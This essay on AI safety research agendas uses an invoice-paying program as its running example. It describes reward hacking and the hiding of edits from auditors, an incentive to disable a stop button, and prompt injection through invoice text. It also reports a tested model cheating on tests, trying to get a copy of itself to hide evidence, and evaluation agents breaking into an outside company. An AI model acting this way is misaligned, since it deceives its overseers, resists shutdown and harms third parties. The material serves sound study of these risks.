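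The learned version is a neural network trained on 50,000 past invoices, each marked honest or fraudulent. Nearly all the fraudulent ones happened to come from new suppliers, so the network learned to treat a new supplier as a sign of fraud. It scores well on past invoices left out of its training, because they follow the same pattern. Then the company buys a competitor and takes on 300 new suppliers. The network blocks their honest invoices, and it lets through a false one from a criminal who has taken over an old supplier's e-mail account. Researchers call such a change in the data distributional shift. This time the accountant can't find the mistake by reading the program, because it is spread over millions of weights.

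The RL version earns 1 point whenever it closes an invoice as matched to an order. If an invoice has no matching order, it can ask the buyer, who finds the missing order 60% of the time, or edit another order to match. Asking earns 0.6 points on average and editing earns 1, so training favors editing. This is reward hacking, which can happen without any wish to deceive.

The company could send in auditors and take away 5 points for every edit they find. If they find a fraction *q* of the edits, editing is worth

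$$(1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-5) = 1 - 6q$$

With *q* at 10%, editing is worth 0.4 points, and asking the buyer becomes the better choice. But if the program happens to find a way to spread an edit over several orders, which auditors notice only 2% of the time, editing is worth 0.88 points, and the program learns from the penalty to hide its edits.

The last version is a language model trained by RL, with tools for reading e-mail, searching the order database, running code and sending money. It has all the problems of the earlier versions. The automatic checks used to reward it are hand-written rules, which may have gaps. Nobody can interpret its weights, and it will receive invoices unlike any in its training data. Its training may have taught it to satisfy the checks in any way that works.

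Tools add two more difficulties. The model may treat a line in an invoice, such as "already approved, pay this account today", as an instruction. It can also write code, so its designers cannot list its possible actions in advance, as they could for a program that chooses between asking and editing. However, the model usually writes out its reasoning in words, which a person or another program can monitor.

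Some safety questions hardly depend on the method. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort the characteristics that matter for safety into three groups: those of the system itself (such as whether people can interpret it), the effect of its surroundings on it (such as whether an operator can intervene), and its effect on its surroundings (such as whether it influences a safety-critical setting). Replacing rules with a neural network changes the first group a great deal, but a company that uses either kind of program to handle payments still needs a way to stop them.

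### Four agendas and the systems they assume

A research agenda has to assume something about the systems it is meant for. Four well-known ones make very different assumptions.

| Agenda | Year | System it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2014 | Any very capable agent, built by any method |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | Machine learning, above all RL agents |
| Prosaic alignment | 2016 | More powerful versions of existing machine learning |
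| Guaranteed safe AI | 2024 | Any AI, paired with a model of the world and a program that checks proofs |

**Agent foundations.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted results that would hold for "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains this approach through the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build this player, but the idea clarified what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar ideal description of general intelligence before anyone built a machine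 smarter than people.

One of their problems is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose the invoice program will earn 10 points this month if it keeps running and nothing if the accountant stops it, which has a 20% chance of happening. Its expected total is 8 points. Disabling the stop button would raise this to 10, so the program has a reason to do it. The company could award the program points for being stopped, but if the award were 12, the program would do best by getting itself stopped, perhaps by making an alarming payment. Only an award of exactly 10 leaves it with no reason to cause or prevent the stop. Soares and Fallenstein describe a technique along these lines, called utility indifference, as a partial solution. One shortcoming is that a program indifferent to the button has no reason to keep it working.

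Another problem is that standard theories of learning treat the agent as separate from the world it learns about, when a real agent is part of that world. For example, if the invoice program fails to pay the electricity bill, it may lose power and stop running. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that covers such agents.

In its 2014 agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conceded that work begun so early might prove irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations. By 2016 MIRI had added a second agenda, aimed at machine learning. According to *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Future of Life Institute), a talk by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, this agenda assumes that future systems will probably resemble more powerful versions of present ones. MIRI noted a fair amount of overlap with its 2014 agenda and with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

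Taylor's main example is relevant to the network that distrusted new suppliers. It uses "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a program must either answer accurately or output "I don't know". Suppose the past invoices fit two explanations, that fraud comes from new suppliers or that it comes with changed bank details. When an old supplier changes its bank details, the explanations give different predictions, so the program refers the invoice to the accountant. Each answer she gives rules out at least one explanation, so a program that starts with *n* explanations, one of them true, needs at most *n* − 1 answers. But nobody can write out a short list of the explanations a deep network might have learned.

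MIRI later moved away from both agendas. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it shifted to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, had concluded by December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", and in 2023 began to prioritize policy and communications over research. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently. The team's original sponsors, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast.

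Some of this research continues. *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and seeks funding for 2027. An earlier paper from the project assumed that only certain actions modify the agent, always with known effects. The 2025 paper assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to a real program's situation.

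The agent foundations agenda was designed not to depend on any particular AI method, so a change of method did not make it obsolete. Its sponsors gave up on it because progress was too slow.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by six researchers, most of them at Google or OpenAI, is about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot, but the five problems it describes apply equally to the invoice program.

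| Problem | In the invoice program |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It floods the order database with searches, and nobody else can use it |
| Reward hacking | It edits orders to match invoices |
| Scalable supervision | The accountant has time to check only one payment in 100 |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a transfer to an unknown account to find out what happens |
| Distributional shift | It meets 300 suppliers unlike those in its training data |

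"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written with robots and game-playing agents in mind. These are no longer the leading systems, but all five of the paper's problems also apply to a language model with tools. Outside testers now measure one of them, reward hacking, in commercial products. The solutions have carried over less well. In 2017, for example, DeepMind researchers built a set of tiny grid worlds to test whether RL agents behaved safely, but a language model that reads e-mail needs very different tests.

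In 2016 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, argued that people might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and thought it would probably be trained with reinforcement learning. He argued for working on prosaic alignment first because nobody knew how to align such a system, and building one would not necessarily teach anybody how. He also had the advantage over MIRI of being able to run experiments on existing systems.

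According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did. One reason he gave was that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. He also set a lower standard for success. In his account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them.

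Christiano's work on learning rewards from people's comparisons grew out of this approach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) expanded the method into a broader agenda for RL agents. OpenAI later used much the same method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, so of the four agendas, prosaic alignment was based on the most accurate guess about the systems that came next. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment in four years, but disbanded it in 2024 after its leaders left. According to MIRI's newsletter, one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

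In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a return to something closer to symbolic methods. People write a precise specification of what must not happen, a mathematical model describes how actions affect the world, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. Because people need to trust only the specification, the model and the verifier, the AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands.

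For the invoice program, "never pay the same invoice twice" is easy to specify, and a proof could cover every possible sequence of payments. "Never pay for goods that did not arrive" is harder because the proof needs a model of deliveries, and if a warehouse worker can sign for an empty box, a valid proof will not prevent the loss. Proofs suit software and mathematics, where the specification can be exact. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, started a £59 million programme on the approach. The leading general-purpose models of October 2026 still came with test results and monitoring rather than proofs of safety.

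### Whether work on present methods will last

Jon Gauthier, then a doctoral student at MIT, raised the main objection to the second and third agendas in 2018. He compared safety researchers to the city planners of the 1890s, when New York had over 100,000 working horses. Their manure threatened public health, so a sensible planner would have worked on removing it. Then cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared.

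Gauthier's analogy contains two warnings. A problem can vanish, as manure did when cars replaced horses, or it can remain but need different solutions. Both horses and cars hit pedestrians, but a remedy for a bolting horse is no use against a speeding car. Gauthier listed features of machine learning that might not last, including RL itself, training that ends before a system goes into use, and learning by small adjustments to weights. He thought most of them were likely to be obsolete within decades.

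Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, both then at DeepMind, rated each assumption on his list that year from 1 to 10 for how heavily safety work relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They relied heavily on RL, broadly defined as an agent receiving some reward signal, and would have been very surprised if general AI did without it. Much of their work concerned what to reward, which does not depend on how the network learns. They also relied heavily on the assumption that an agent picks from a fixed set of separate actions, the only such assumption they did not strongly expect to hold. Krakovna also pointed out that a planner in the age of horses could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts.

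These were quick, intuitive ratings by two people whose own work was at stake. Eight years later, the ratings look fairly accurate. The leading systems are still neural networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights, and RL has become more important. The assumption the two doubted has also held in one sense, since a language model picks every token from a fixed vocabulary. But the model can combine tokens into programs and e-mails, so the fixed set no longer limits what it can do.

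A simple formula shows what the dispute turns on. Let *p* be the chance that present methods are still in use when the most dangerous systems arrive, and *f* the fraction of today's work that would carry over if they aren't. The share of the work's value that survives, on average, is

$$V = p + (1-p)f$$

The history of the field can be used to estimate *p*. In Hao's list of dominant techniques, the leading family changed three times in about six decades, a rate of roughly 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of no change in *T* years is 0.95 to the power *T*.

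| Years until the most dangerous systems | *p* | *V* if 30% carries over | *V* if 70% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Suppose that safety research that isn't tied to a particular method always keeps its full value but advances more slowly, because nobody can test it on real systems. If dangerous systems are 20 years away and 30% of the value of experimental work carries over to new methods, the untied research is the better choice only if it advances at more than 55% of the speed of experimental work. If they are five years away, the threshold is 84%. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon should therefore lean towards research on present methods, while Gauthier's warning matters more to someone who expects them later. In a late 2023 survey of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years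 until general AI, which is consistent with the organisation's loss of hope in slow theoretical work.

The 5% is a crude average, and *f* is a guess that varies between pieces of work. Since 2016, *f* seems to have been high for problem statements, like those in *Concrete Problems*, and low for particular tests and tools. The formula also omits two benefits. Work on present systems protects the people who use them now, even if it has no value later, and safety research can influence which methods last, as RL from human feedback did.

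For a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025, an AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. *p* could still be higher than 24%, because the question was about scaling alone. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect a large neural network with a few new parts, to which most present safety work would apply. The survey also predates GPT-5 and later developments.

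Yann LeCun's dissent is more specific. In an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favors systems that learn to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan. If he is right, monitoring a model's written reasoning may stop being useful, because such systems need not reason in words. But they would still be deep networks, so research on how networks handle unfamiliar data and on how to interpret them would have a good chance of still applying.

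Neither view settles what to study now, because a system does not have to be generally intelligent to do damage.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The best public measurements of reward hacking in a leading model come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, it estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

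METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

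The cheating made the time horizon almost impossible to estimate. Suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards those four tasks. For Sol, the same three choices gave these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
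|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Sol's behaviour resembles the invoice program's edits, and training that rewards code for passing tests is an obvious possible cause. METR's results do not prove that RL caused the behaviour, though, because METR did not compare the model before and after RL. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it reports only the cheating it detected.

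Signs of concealment were more worrying than the cheating. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. It would be more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing the plan down.

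METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents caused damage outside the test environment by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A separate METR investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

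OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

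These are the companies' own accounts. The pauses show that both companies considered RL risky enough to stop some of it at considerable cost, but not that RL caused the incidents. In 2016 reward hacking was mostly a problem in simulated robots and video games. Ten years later it is a reason to study RL-trained language models, whether or not any forecast about general AI is correct.

### Research, deployment and harm

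The amount of harm that a system does depends on how often people use it, how often it fails and how much each failure costs. Suppose that one company pays most of its invoices with rules and gives the awkward ones to a language model:

| | Payments a year | Failures | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $50,000 |
| Language model with tools | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | $5,000 | $100,000 |

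The language model handles 1% as many payments as the rule-based system but loses twice as much money. With slightly different figures, the rule-based system would do more damage. In either case, a count of papers would not show which system does more damage.

A rule-based system can do great harm even if it is of no interest to AI researchers. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, and rightly claimed benefits while out of work in the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Anyone who read the rule could have seen the mistake, and critics pointed it out early on. The problem was who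 had the power to stop the system, and research on neural networks would not have changed that.

Use of language models is growing very quickly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers that May, reports that revenue from the most advanced models rose by over 400% in a year and that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users. Revenue is only a rough measure of use, since prices change, and "incidents" can range from a wrong answer to a serious loss.

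Measures of deployment can also miss important systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation and had no customers, so judging importance by number of users would have put theirs at zero.
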